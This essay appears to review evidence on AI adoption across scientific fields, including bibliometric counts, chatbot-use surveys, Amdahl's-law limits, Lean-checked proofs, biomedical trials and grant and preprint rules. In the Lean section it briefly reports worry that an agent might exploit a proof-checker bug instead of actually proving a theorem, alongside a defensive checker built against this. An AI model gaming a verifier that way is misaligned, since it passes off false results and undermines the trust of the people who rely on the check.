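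Most earlier counts searched for AI-related words, so they could include papers that discuss AI without using it, such as an essay on the ethics of chatbots. Reading for methods avoids this problem. Castro-Torres and colleagues also ran a word search, with 60 terms, and compared the two results. More papers mentioned AI than used it in engineering and the physical sciences, and in the social sciences and humanities. The team suggests that many engineers were developing AI methods without applying them to a research question, while many social scientists were commenting on AI.

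Their percentages leave out works that report no method at all, such as purely theoretical essays. In 2024 the shares that used AI as a method were:

| Domain | Share using AI | Leading field | Lowest fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | Computer science, 23.5% | Chemistry, materials science |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | Neuroscience, 10% | Ecology, agricultural and biological sciences (below 1%) |
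| Health sciences | 3.8% | Cardiology, 5.4% | Most fields between 3% and 4% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | Business and management, 5.7% | Education, arts and humanities (below 1%) |

Differences within a domain are often larger than those between domains. Neuroscientists were more than ten times as likely as ecologists to report an AI method, although both are life scientists. Chemistry and materials science ranked lowest among the physical sciences but still above most fields in the other three domains.

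AI adoption began growing rapidly in almost every field around 2016. Between 2005 and 2024 it grew 20-fold in medicine, 23-fold in dentistry, and at least fourfold in every field except control and systems engineering, which already used a lot of AI. Recent growth was exponential in every field except mathematics.

All these shares are probably too low, because abstracts leave out a lot. Castro-Torres and colleagues tested this on about 350,000 articles in the journal PLOS ONE. They found an AI method in 2.1 percent of the articles when they searched the abstracts, and in 7.6 percent when they searched the methods sections. They doubt that the figure for science as a whole is as high as 7.6 percent, since PLOS ONE publishes mostly empirical, quantitative work.

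The undercount also differs between domains. Methods sections showed three times as much AI use as abstracts in the health sciences, but almost five times as much in the social sciences and humanities (11.2 percent against 2.4 percent). The low adoption in the last row of the table may therefore partly reflect how social scientists write abstracts.

Growth rates estimated from abstracts may also be too high. In PLOS ONE, the share of abstracts with an AI method more than quadrupled, from 1.1 percent in the years up to 2019 to 4.6 percent in 2020–2024. In the methods sections of the same articles, the share slightly more than doubled, from 5.6 to 12.4 percent. Authors had apparently started to mention AI methods in the abstract that they would previously have mentioned only later in the paper. A logistic curve fitted to abstracts will therefore count some of this change in reporting as adoption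 and overestimate the growth rate b.

These figures mostly cover AI that collects or analyses data, such as a neural network that classifies medical images. Castro-Torres and colleagues excluded the use of chatbots such as ChatGPT for spellchecking, literature searches or coding. The 3.8 percent share in the health sciences is therefore compatible with most health researchers using a chatbot throughout the day.

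### Papers that use a foundation model

In a narrower count, Trişović and colleagues listed 1,629 foundation models and found 522,248 papers that cite at least one. Foundation models are expensive to train, but others can then adapt them to many tasks. They include the language models behind chatbots, as well as models that recognise images or predict protein structures.

Researchers can cite a model without using it, so the team had a language model read the sentences around each citation and decide whether the researchers mentioned the cited model as background, used it as it was, or customized it by training it further on their own data. The team counted only the last two as adoption. Counting every citation would have overstated adoption over the previous five years by 160 percent.

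Adoption rose from 0.06 percent of publications in 2016 to 1.5 percent in 2024. Linguistics was far ahead at 38 percent, followed by computer science at 19 percent and engineering at 4.3 percent. Adoption had reached 1 percent in 17 of the 23 fields. For comparison, an estimated 36 percent of biomedical studies use microscopy, and an estimated 8 to 11 percent of computational science papers rely on supercomputers.

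Scientists used surprisingly old models. When the papers came out, the models were on average 3.3 years old in linguistics and chemistry, 5.8 in materials science and 6 in physics, so a typical physics paper from 2024 relied on a model from about 2018. The models were also small. Nearly three quarters of those that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with just over a quarter of the models that developers built that year.

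Trišović and colleagues see untapped potential where researchers still use old models, and they are probably right for tasks that involve reasoning or language. But vision models made up 62 percent of the use they found. If a biologist's program from 2018 counts cells correctly, a newer one may add little, and switching halfway through a project would make the old and new counts hard to compare. Using an old model is evidence of slow adoption only if a newer one would do the job noticeably better.

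### Why linguistics leads only one ranking

AI use is high in computer science in both studies (23.5 and 19 percent), but their results differ for many other fields. In the foundation model study, linguistics has twice the share of computer science, whereas the highest figure that Castro-Torres and colleagues report for any field in the social sciences and humanities is 5.7 percent, for business and management.

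The most likely reason is how the study defined its fields. Trišović and colleagues took them from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers that can assign a paper to several fields, and counted each such paper in all of its fields. If computer scientists test a translation program, their paper can raise the figure for linguistics as well as for computer science. The 38 percent probably reflects computational work on language much more than the work of people who record endangered dialects.

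How far AI has spread in a field also depends on which kind of AI we count. A neuroscientist who trains a small network from scratch on her own recordings of brain activity uses AI as a method but hasn't used a foundation model. Linguists study text, which pretrained language models handle well, so a linguist who uses AI has little reason to build a model from scratch.

The studies also divide by different totals. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 works, of which 400 report a research method and 40 use AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues would divide by the 400 and put adoption at 10 percent, while dividing by all publications would give 4 percent. The first method makes fields with many essays look more advanced, so the difference in totals cannot explain why linguistics does so well in the other study. It is still a good reason not to combine figures from both studies in one ranking.

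Finally, the foundation model study looked at citations anywhere in the text, while the other study looked at abstracts. Researchers who use a language model to sort interview transcripts may consider it too routine to mention in the abstract, but they will often cite it in the body of the paper.

### What scientists ask ChatGPT

Neither ranking covers everyday chatbot use. The best recent evidence on that comes from OpenAI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a plan that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. An automatic classifier sorted the messages by research activity.

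Over half of the average scientist's messages to AI were for reading and learning (28 percent) or writing and communication (27 percent), according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) had already reported in January that scientists and engineers used ChatGPT mostly for writing and least for analysis and calculation.

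According to 智东西, 68 percent of the scientists also sent ChatGPT at least three messages in which they explored or refined research ideas. In 36 percent of such messages they wanted it to improve an idea they already had, and in 23 percent they wanted it to propose a research question.

After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did so more often when the task required more expertise. This looks much more like adoption than automation. They weren't necessarily happy with the other two thirds of the answers, because they could also have corrected bad paragraphs by hand, which the logs would not show.

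Liao and colleagues compared biology, chemistry and materials science, computer science, earth and planetary science, engineering, mathematics, and physics. They did not include medicine, the social sciences or the humanities. They also asked 251 scientists in the seven fields to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. In mathematics and statistics, 31 percent of respondents thought AI would cut this to less than three years, compared with 28 percent in computer science and only 10 percent in engineering. This order is consistent with physical work limiting how much AI can speed up research. But the survey averaged only about 36 respondents per field, so the difference between 31 and 28 percent is not meaningful, and even the gap between these two fields and engineering is uncertain.

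The respondents estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI, and 2.8 times as fast when writing research software. These are guesses about single tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much a whole field has sped up, and they may be inaccurate even for those tasks. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville objects in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. This sample may overrepresent enthusiasts, because everyone in it had signed up for ChatGPT.

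The study also has a conflict of interest. Liao is a paid contractor at OpenAI, the other two authors work there, and one of them also has a post at Duke University. OpenAI's *Science* news page lists the study and an offer of free access for 200,000 researchers under the same date, 16 November 2026. Outsiders can't easily check the results because the team protected the scientists' privacy by not reading their messages. This also meant that nobody checked the classifier's labels by hand.

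The study does report some findings that are unfavorable to ChatGPT. The most common complaint, from 45 percent of those surveyed, was the time it takes to check and correct its output. The breakdown of messages by activity is probably about right for keen users. The study can't be used to estimate adoption, because it sampled only people who were already users.

### Looking for a bend in 2022

If nearly everyone reads and writes with AI, we might expect papers to look different. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for such changes in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, covering computer science, mathematics, physics, the health sciences and the life sciences. For each discipline, they measured features such as vocabulary, paper length, variety of topics, and the number of references and coauthors.

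Many of these were already changing before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so a simple comparison of before and after would be misleading. The team instead fitted a line that can bend in 2022:

y = a + b₁(year − 2015) + b₂ max(0, year − 2022)

Here y is the quantity measured, such as the average number of references. It changes by b₁ a year up to 2022 and by b₁ + b₂ a year afterwards. If b₂ is close to zero, the old trend continued.

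In most cases the team found no clear change in the trend. Computer science papers had been getting more alike for years, and after 2022 this slowed slightly. Scientific terminology did not get thinner in any discipline. Topics in the health and life sciences seemed to converge suddenly, but most of this convergence disappeared when the team removed standard phrases about licences and author contributions that journals had begun to require.

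The title somewhat overstates the results. Bekkerman and colleagues' supplementary tables contain 95 tests for a bend, and 25 of them are statistically significant at the 1 percent level, where chance alone would produce about one. Some of the 25 are small, and the team attributes others to the pandemic. The largest are in the number of computer science papers, where the yearly increase rose from about 1,200 papers to 3,500 in North America and from 1,000 to 4,500 in Asia. The team associates this with language models, but a boom in AI research would have had the same effect, because most AI papers are computer science papers.

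Finding no bend is also weak evidence that there was none. Each line is based on 11 annual figures, only three of them from after 2022, so a moderate change could easily go undetected.

Changes in word use give a rough ranking of fields by how much AI-assisted writing they contain. Of 14,484 words, 796 became much more common after 2022, such as "underscore", and 199 became less common, such as "good". The shift was largest in computer science, somewhat smaller in the health and life sciences, smaller again in physics, and almost absent in mathematics.

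AI use can be widespread while research trends stay mostly unbroken. As long as the soil bacteria laboratory used AI only for polishing and lookups, its papers would have had the usual topics and number of authors. Bekkerman and colleagues have shown that high adoption had not visibly reorganised research by 2025, but most of the work in the papers they studied was done before agents could take over much of it.

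### What predicts adoption

Closeness to computer science is the best-supported predictor of how far AI has spread in a field. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that papers with AI methods cite computer science more than other papers do and cluster in a few topics with strong ties to it. A field with such ties has people who can make the software work and journal reviewers who understand it. These ties should matter less for chatbots, and in the previous section's comparison of AI waves, generative AI did spread more evenly than older methods.

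How far AI has spread in a field also depends on the form of the field's data. Trišović and colleagues found that vision models dominate in many fields, probably because so many scientists have more images than they can look at. Language models dominate only in linguistics, psychology and economics, where much of the material is text. An ecologist who counts beetles by hand has neither images nor text for a model to process.

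A lack of training seems to limit the more demanding uses. In 2024, 1.1 percent of publications used a foundation model without customizing it, and only 0.3 percent customized one, which takes more skill. In chemistry, use without customization grew by 162 percent a year over three years, and customization grew by 68 percent. In biology, use without customization grew by 107 percent a year and customization by 28 percent. As ready-made tools improve, a lack of training should hold back fewer people.

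The evidence on access to computing power is more mixed. Trišović and colleagues think cost and technical difficulty plausibly explain why scientists stick to small models. They also found that papers using larger models appeared in more prestigious journals, but well-funded laboratories can afford large models and tend to publish in such journals anyway. The use of closed models, which run on a company's own computers, grew by 423 percent a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24 percent for models that anyone can download. Laboratories can pay to use closed models without owning the hardware to run them. National wealth doesn't reliably predict AI use either. Rich countries publish the most AI-based papers per person, but Castro-Torres and colleagues found that such papers made up the largest share of national research output in a belt of countries from Indonesia to Algeria.

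Career stage is often mentioned but poorly measured. Bekkerman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that AI-assisted writing was growing fastest among less established scientists and non-native English speakers. Both groups have more to gain from help with their prose, so the result may not apply to data analysis or experiments. Liao and colleagues compared scientists under 30, in their thirties, and 40 or over, but all of them already used ChatGPT. The comparison can therefore show how each age group uses AI, but not which group is more likely to adopt it.

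The last predictor is how good AI already is at the work. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to a summary in Business Science Daily, *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, not on the problems they considered hardest. If that holds generally, researchers in a field with low adoption may, like Georgia's corn farmers, just lack a version that works for them, and adoption could rise within months of one appearing.

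### How old the figures are

A paper published in early 2024 may describe a project that began in mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed. Databases then take time to add the paper. When Trišović and colleagues did their analysis, their database still had fewer publications for 2024 than for 2023, so they calculated growth rates only up to 2023. Castro-Torres and colleagues downloaded their data in February 2025 and published in 2026. Someone who quotes their 2024 shares at the end of 2026 is mostly describing choices researchers made three or four years earlier.

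The delay does more than make every figure too low. As long as adoption is far below its ceiling, the early part of an S-curve is close to exponential, so

current share ≈ measured share × (1 + g)^L

where g is the annual growth rate and L is the lag in years. With a lag of two years, the use of foundation models in materials science, which grew by 29 percent a year, would be 1.7 times the measured share. In chemistry, at 162 percent a year, it would be 6.9 times. No field can keep up such growth for long, so 6.9 is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. But the correction is so uneven that it can reverse a ranking. Suppose one field has a measured share of 4 percent and grows by 20 percent a year, while another has 2 percent and doubles every year. After two years, the first is at 5.8 percent and the second at 8.

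The lag between finishing a paper and making it public also varies between fields. Computer scientists often post a preprint as soon as they finish, while a paper in a field without that habit can spend a year or more in review. Computer science's adoption figures may be high partly because its papers appear sooner.

Mathematics is the clearest example of how such data alone can mislead forecasts. By the end of 2026, automation had gone further there than in almost any other field, even though mathematics was the only field without exponential growth up to 2024 and its vocabulary had hardly changed by 2025. From those two results alone, a forecaster would have expected it to be among the last fields to automate.

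## Why some research is easier to automate

Mathematics probably overtook other fields in 2026 because a computer can check a proof within minutes. Even if every researcher were eager to use AI, fields would speed up by very different amounts, depending on how easily people can check a result, how much usable data they have, and how much of the work is physical or involves waiting.

### Amdahl's law

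The soil bacteria laboratory's ceiling of 1.33 follows from a general rule about any process that AI speeds up only in part. Let f be the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by the time it used to take, and let s be the speed-up on that share. The remaining 1 − f takes as long as before, so the speed-up of the whole process is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the work they can share.

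Suppose AI does its share ten times as fast, so s = 10. If that share is 80 percent, a project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 + 8 = 28, and S is about 3.6. If it is only 30 percent, the project takes 70 + 3 = 73 days, and S is about 1.4. As s grows without limit, f/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f).

| Share sped up (f) | s = 10 | s = 100 | s without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
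| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If AI does 80% of a field's work ten times faster (f = 0.8), the field's research as a whole goes 3.6 times faster (S = 3.6). Making the AI ten times faster again raises S to 4.8, while extending the original AI to another tenth of the work raises it to 5.3. A forecaster therefore learns more from which tasks AI can't yet do in a field than from how fast it does the others.

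The formula assumes that researchers do each step as often as before, one after another. Real laboratories can often do better by rearranging the steps. A chemist who used to make and test 50 catalysts might simulate a thousand and make only the best five, which shortens the slow part of the project. The formula can also be too optimistic. If checking AI's output takes a tenth of the project's original time, S in the 80 percent case falls from 3.6 to 2.6. S measures how much sooner one project ends, not how many projects a laboratory finishes in a year.

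### Proofs that a computer can check

At the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for each solution. Pagel recounts that two more were solved that year with the help of AI.

Smaller results came first. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported results on long-standing problems in areas from coding theory to group theory.

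For about 90 years, nobody had known whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow could break down. In September, an OpenAI system proved that it can by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time, as the company explains in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The system used 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). They needed 88 hours, and turning the proof into a form a computer could check took another 17, according to OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in a post of the same name.

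OpenAI's mass release of results in October was much cheaper. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 results from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said 63 percent of these were full solutions, or about 6 percent of the problems its model tried. Leech and colleagues guess, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000, including the failures.

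A success rate of 6 percent is fine when failures take this little time. The soil bacteria laboratory needs 30 weeks in the incubators to test one idea. If 6 percent of its ideas were right, each success would take an average of 500 weeks, or almost ten years, of incubator time.

Checking proofs quickly depends largely on Lean, a programming language for writing them. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows logically from earlier ones, so nobody has to understand the argument to know that it works. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he released on 20 November, consists of 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, one person working full time would need about 20 years to read them, whereas volunteers checked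 the Lean version in about a day.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how they checked the proof. They followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the proof appeared. The first was whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it, because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The second was whether the code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof. The third was whether the code proves that statement, or whether someone had altered a definition somewhere in the 17 million lines. Two independent programs confirmed that the statement was Mathlib's. The fourth was whether the proof could exploit a bug in Lean itself. Several proof-checking programs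 by different programmers accepted the exported file. One took 27 minutes and 42 seconds and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026).

*Riemann con leche* (Joachim Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs people found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, because AI had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

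A proof checker lets an AI agent try many approaches during a search and keep whichever one passes. It also lets developers reward a model during training for each proof the checker accepts, without paying a mathematician to grade it. Agents learned to write code well for similar reasons. Google DeepMind points to the huge amount of code available for training and to automatic tests of whether the code works.

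Much of mathematics still lacks this kind of certainty. Only 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had listed three proofs as withdrawn and 14 as repaired. A Lean proof also does not show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written one. The theorem holds either way, but anyone who wants to learn from the written argument has to check it separately.

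AI is also making it easier to check proofs written in ordinary prose. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad, also a mathematician, had already spent months studying it. Some eight hours after posting the proof, Vakil reported that AI models had helped several readers find problems with it. If AI can do this reliably, theoretical work that nobody has translated into Lean will also become easier to automate.

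### Questions and new fields

Proof is only part of mathematics, and the philosopher Toby Ord thinks it isn't the most important part (*Mathematics is Much More than Proof*). Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on calculation, until machines took it over. Software then took over much of the routine manipulation of symbols. Ord sees the automation of proof as the next step. He places at least two kinds of work above proof: asking good questions and opening new fields.

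Ord begins his argument about questions by noting that there are more possible mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than particles in the observable universe. A machine that had to go through them all, settling each in a microsecond, would not reach the unit-distance problem before the stars burned out. Yet mathematicians somehow find the interesting questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the dull ones. By Ord's measure, finding the question could be most of the work, since a theorem that answers a yes-or-no question contains only one more bit of information than the question did.

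He thinks new fields matter even more, because they let people ask questions that nobody could state before. Before the seventeenth century, nobody could formulate a question about variance. Someone could have explained the main ideas behind curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody came up with them for another two thousand years.

Ord says there is very little evidence on whether AI can do such work, but he gives a good reason to expect AI to do it later than proof. No program can check whether a question was worth asking, so developers have neither good training data nor an automatic reward for this work.

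Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, accepts most of this but argues that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. He adds that the ability to solve well-defined problems should matter even more in AI research. Patel also thinks that progress has favoured the parts of mathematics where checking matters most, such as finding counterexamples. The October results only partly fit this view, since Leech and colleagues classify just 21 percent of them as counterexamples.

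Ord wrote in August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, but neither refutes him, because both questions were already old. By Amdahl's law, if finding questions takes 20 percent of the work and AI can't help with it, mathematics can't speed up more than fivefold. But AI doesn't have to wait for new questions, because mathematicians have built up a large stock of open ones over centuries. OpenAI's model left more than 3,000 problems unsolved in October alone. A shortage of good questions might slow mathematics eventually, but probably not in the next few years if we measure progress by the number of theorems proved.

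In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon be superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics. Three years earlier, AI could not reliably add two numbers. Litt worries more that human understanding could stall if universities do not adapt. How much that matters depends on what mathematicians value.

### Experiments that someone has already done

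A field without proof checkers can still automate much of its work if it has enough data. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, on structures that laboratories had measured and shared over about half a century, so biologists had in effect done the slow physical work in advance. The program also gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, which researchers can use to see where they most need an experiment.

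Few fields have an archive like that. In *AI in Science*, another 2026 paper, the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl break research into stages and argue that the gains from AI differ between stages and between fields. They contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, where there are few anomalies (observations that existing theory can't explain) for a model to learn from. The design stage gains a great deal from tools such as AlphaFold, while the tools for generating questions are subtler.

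Agrawal and colleagues assume that some steps require human judgement, such as working back from a puzzling observation to a possible explanation, especially where data are scarce. They also assume that AI helps scientists search rather than replacing them. Their model can't be evidence for its own assumptions, and the October proofs that came from a single prompt are hard to fit into it. The breakdown by stage is still useful because it suggests estimating f separately for each stage. AI might speed up nearly all of the design work in a protein laboratory but almost none of the work of deciding what an odd result means.

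The differences within a discipline can be large. Jian Gao and Dashun Wang compared verb–noun pairs that describe what scientists do, such as "identify gene", with similar pairs from AI papers and patents. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* (2024), tasks in biological systems, which models organisms by computer, were four times as likely to match something AI could do as tasks in horticulture or food science. The papers they studied end in 2019, so the matches are weak evidence of what today's language models can do, but a single forecast for "biology" would still hide large differences between its fields.

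Data may also exist in a form that AI can't use. Google DeepMind mentions restricted genetic data and results buried in PDFs, and expects that an analysis that now takes years of doctoral work could run in days if agents had secure access. Agents can extract the data from PDFs themselves. Knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how to get a particular cell line to grow, is harder to supply. Scientists have begun to write some of it into instruction files for their agents, but they can't include knowledge they don't realize they have.

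### Cells and patients

Marinka Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, compares mathematics, where checking costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Because the tests are only partly informative, a hypothesis can pass one and still be false. Suppose one in ten of an AI system's hypotheses is true, and an experiment detects 80 percent of the true ones but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of the false ones. Of 1,000 hypotheses, 80 true ones and 45 false ones will pass, so a hypothesis that passes is only 64 percent likely to be true. A second, independent success raises this to 97 percent but requires repeating the experiment, whereas a proof needs to pass only once.

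Several AI systems have made discoveries in biology that laboratories then confirmed, although Zitnik thinks that the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MITテクノロジーレビュー's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports doubts about calling AI the discoverer, since new scientific knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. The pace of biology depends more on how many AI findings a laboratory can test in a year than on who gets credit for them.

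Medicine has the longest waits for results. On 9 September 2026, the drug company Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. Phase 3 trials are large, late-stage tests of whether a drug works well enough to approve. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Even if all goes well, the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years, so patients would probably wait until 2029 or 2030. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to settle a question that had been open for 90 years, but no agent can find out that quickly whether a patient's lungs will be better a year later.

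If a drug takes four years to discover and another eight to get through trials and approvals, AI that made discovery instantaneous would make the whole process only 1.5 times faster. But most drugs that enter human trials fail, so AI could help much more by choosing better drugs to test, just as it could help the soil bacteria laboratory by choosing better projects. Companies will need to run many more trials like rentosertib's before anyone can tell whether AI chooses better drugs.

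### Where the work piles up

The broadest evidence on these bottlenecks comes from the September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Codreanu and colleagues combined a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. To find the scientists among Gemini's users, they removed non-work and educational conversations, then kept only those from the occupations in which most research takes place. They used a classifier to pick out the scientific ones. They sorted all three datasets by the same list of scientific tasks.

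Scientists used Gemini more than their share of employment would predict. They mostly used general language models for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, simulations and classification in their own field. These uses overlapped little, and surveyed scientists used specialised models about as much as coding assistants, so counting only chatbots would miss much of the AI used in science.

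Respondents reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times, well below the 1.9 times that scientists in OpenAI's survey guessed for their work with AI. The two figures would be compatible if AI helped with a bit over a third of the week's work, although both are users' own guesses.

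Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that the share was highest in the health and life sciences. Codreanu doesn't expect better models to remove the need for checking, because clinical tests and replication are part of the scientific method.

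About 44 percent of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later steps such as experiments and data collection, which helps explain the growing backlogs of untested hypotheses. But only about a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and even in the physical sciences and engineering the share was closer to a third. Laboratory work is an important limit, but apparently not the first one most scientists reach. Codreanu mentions the cost of large simulations and a lack of good data and benchmarks as limits in computational fields.

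The survey warrants caution. The scientists came from online panels in the United States and Britain, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and Google sells AI. The team also did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses. Codreanu suspects that most are at least plausible, but if they are poor, leaving them untested loses little. About half of the respondents also said that AI pushed them towards safer projects. If they are right, some of the seven hours went into less important research. The finding that bottlenecks moved downstream is more credible than the time savings, because it is less flattering to Google and is what Amdahl's law would predict.

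### Laboratories run by robots

Automated laboratories, where robots run experiments that software has planned, are the most direct way to ease the physical limit. Google DeepMind and the biotechnology companies Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in them, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network.

How much robots can help depends on how much of the physical work is handling rather than waiting. Suppose the soil bacteria laboratory spends 12 of its 30 weeks of experiments moving, feeding and measuring bacteria, and the other 18 letting them grow. Robots that work ten times as fast as people cut the handling to 1.2 weeks. If an agent also does the desk work in one week, a project takes about 20 weeks instead of 40. Further improvements in robots or AI can't get it below the 18 weeks the bacteria take to grow.

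The number of results per year can grow much more than that. Robots work at night and can look after many more incubators than ten people. If the laboratory bought ten times as many incubators, it could run ten times as many projects at once, although each would still take 20 weeks. Running projects in parallel works well for testing a thousand compounds independently, but badly when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Ten such rounds would need at least 180 weeks of growth, or about three and a half years, no matter how many robots the laboratory had. AI could then help only by finding the answer in fewer rounds.

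For now, automated laboratories are expensive, at an early stage and suitable for only some fields. James Zou told Hall that they mostly handle some chemistry experiments and that researchers may not be able to afford them. Google DeepMind suggests that governments build shared laboratories and let researchers book time, as physicists already do at national laboratories. Simulations could replace some experiments, but simulating larger and more complex experiments requires more complex models, and the data to train them are scarce.

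Chemistry and materials science will probably benefit from automated laboratories years before research on animals does. Clinical trials will benefit least, because they need patients who have the disease, agree to take part and are followed long enough to show whether the treatment works.

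## What journals, preprint servers and funders can slow

Unlike the time bacteria take to grow, the delays caused by funders, preprint servers and journals come from rules that people wrote and could change. To see how long these delays are, suppose the soil bacteria laboratory lets an agent do nearly all its desk work. The agent proposes an experiment, drafts the grant application, analyses the measurements and writes the paper. The laboratory then has to get this work past a funder, a preprint server, a journal's editors and its referees, the outside experts who advise editors on what to publish.

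### The grant application

An American laboratory of this kind would probably apply to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's funder of biomedical research. Since 25 September 2025, NIH (2025) has accepted no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It also doesn't consider an application to be the applicant's own idea if AI substantially developed any section. If NIH discovers this use of AI after making the award, it can withhold future awards, end the grant and refer the case for a misconduct investigation. The University of California, San Francisco requires investigators to certify that they comply, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

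The agent may therefore help with parts of the application, but it may not invent the project and write it up. The notice doesn't define "substantially", and NIH would struggle to catch a scientist who reworded an agent's idea. The notice also doesn't limit the use of AI in the research itself, so the agent can do all the analysis once the laboratory has its money.

NIH introduced the cap after some investigators used AI to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3 percent of applicants in 2024 submitted more than six. But the cap matters more when money is scarce. In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, the biomedical blogger DrugMonkey (2026) puts the success rate at about 13 percent in fiscal year 2025, down from about 20 percent. That drop raises the number of applications a scientist with average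 chances needs per grant from five to almost eight, which is more than the cap allows in a year.

The cap hasn't kept the total number of applications down. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, even before the small-business deadlines, compared with the previous record of 33,640 in the May 2026 round. AI is probably only part of the reason, since DrugMonkey points out that many good proposals that failed in 2025 were submitted again the next year. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) reports that NIH made fewer awards and took longer to make them over two years, amid a government shutdown and shifting policies.

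Waiting for a grant probably slows a laboratory more than the rule about who drafts the application does. Suppose the soil biologists wait 40 weeks for a grant and then need 40 weeks for the project. An agent that cuts the desk work from ten weeks to one shortens the total from 80 weeks to 71, so the speed-up is 1.13 instead of the 1.3 it would be without the wait. Established laboratories can avoid most of the wait by overlapping their grants, but new groups can't.

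### The preprint server

Researchers used to face almost no obstacles to posting a preprint, but arXiv, the server for physics, mathematics and computer science, has become stricter. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which means that growth rose from about 10 percent a year to about 40 percent. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, many of whom are volunteers. The Chinese technology writer 闻乐 (2026) reports that submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while those in other categories roughly doubled.

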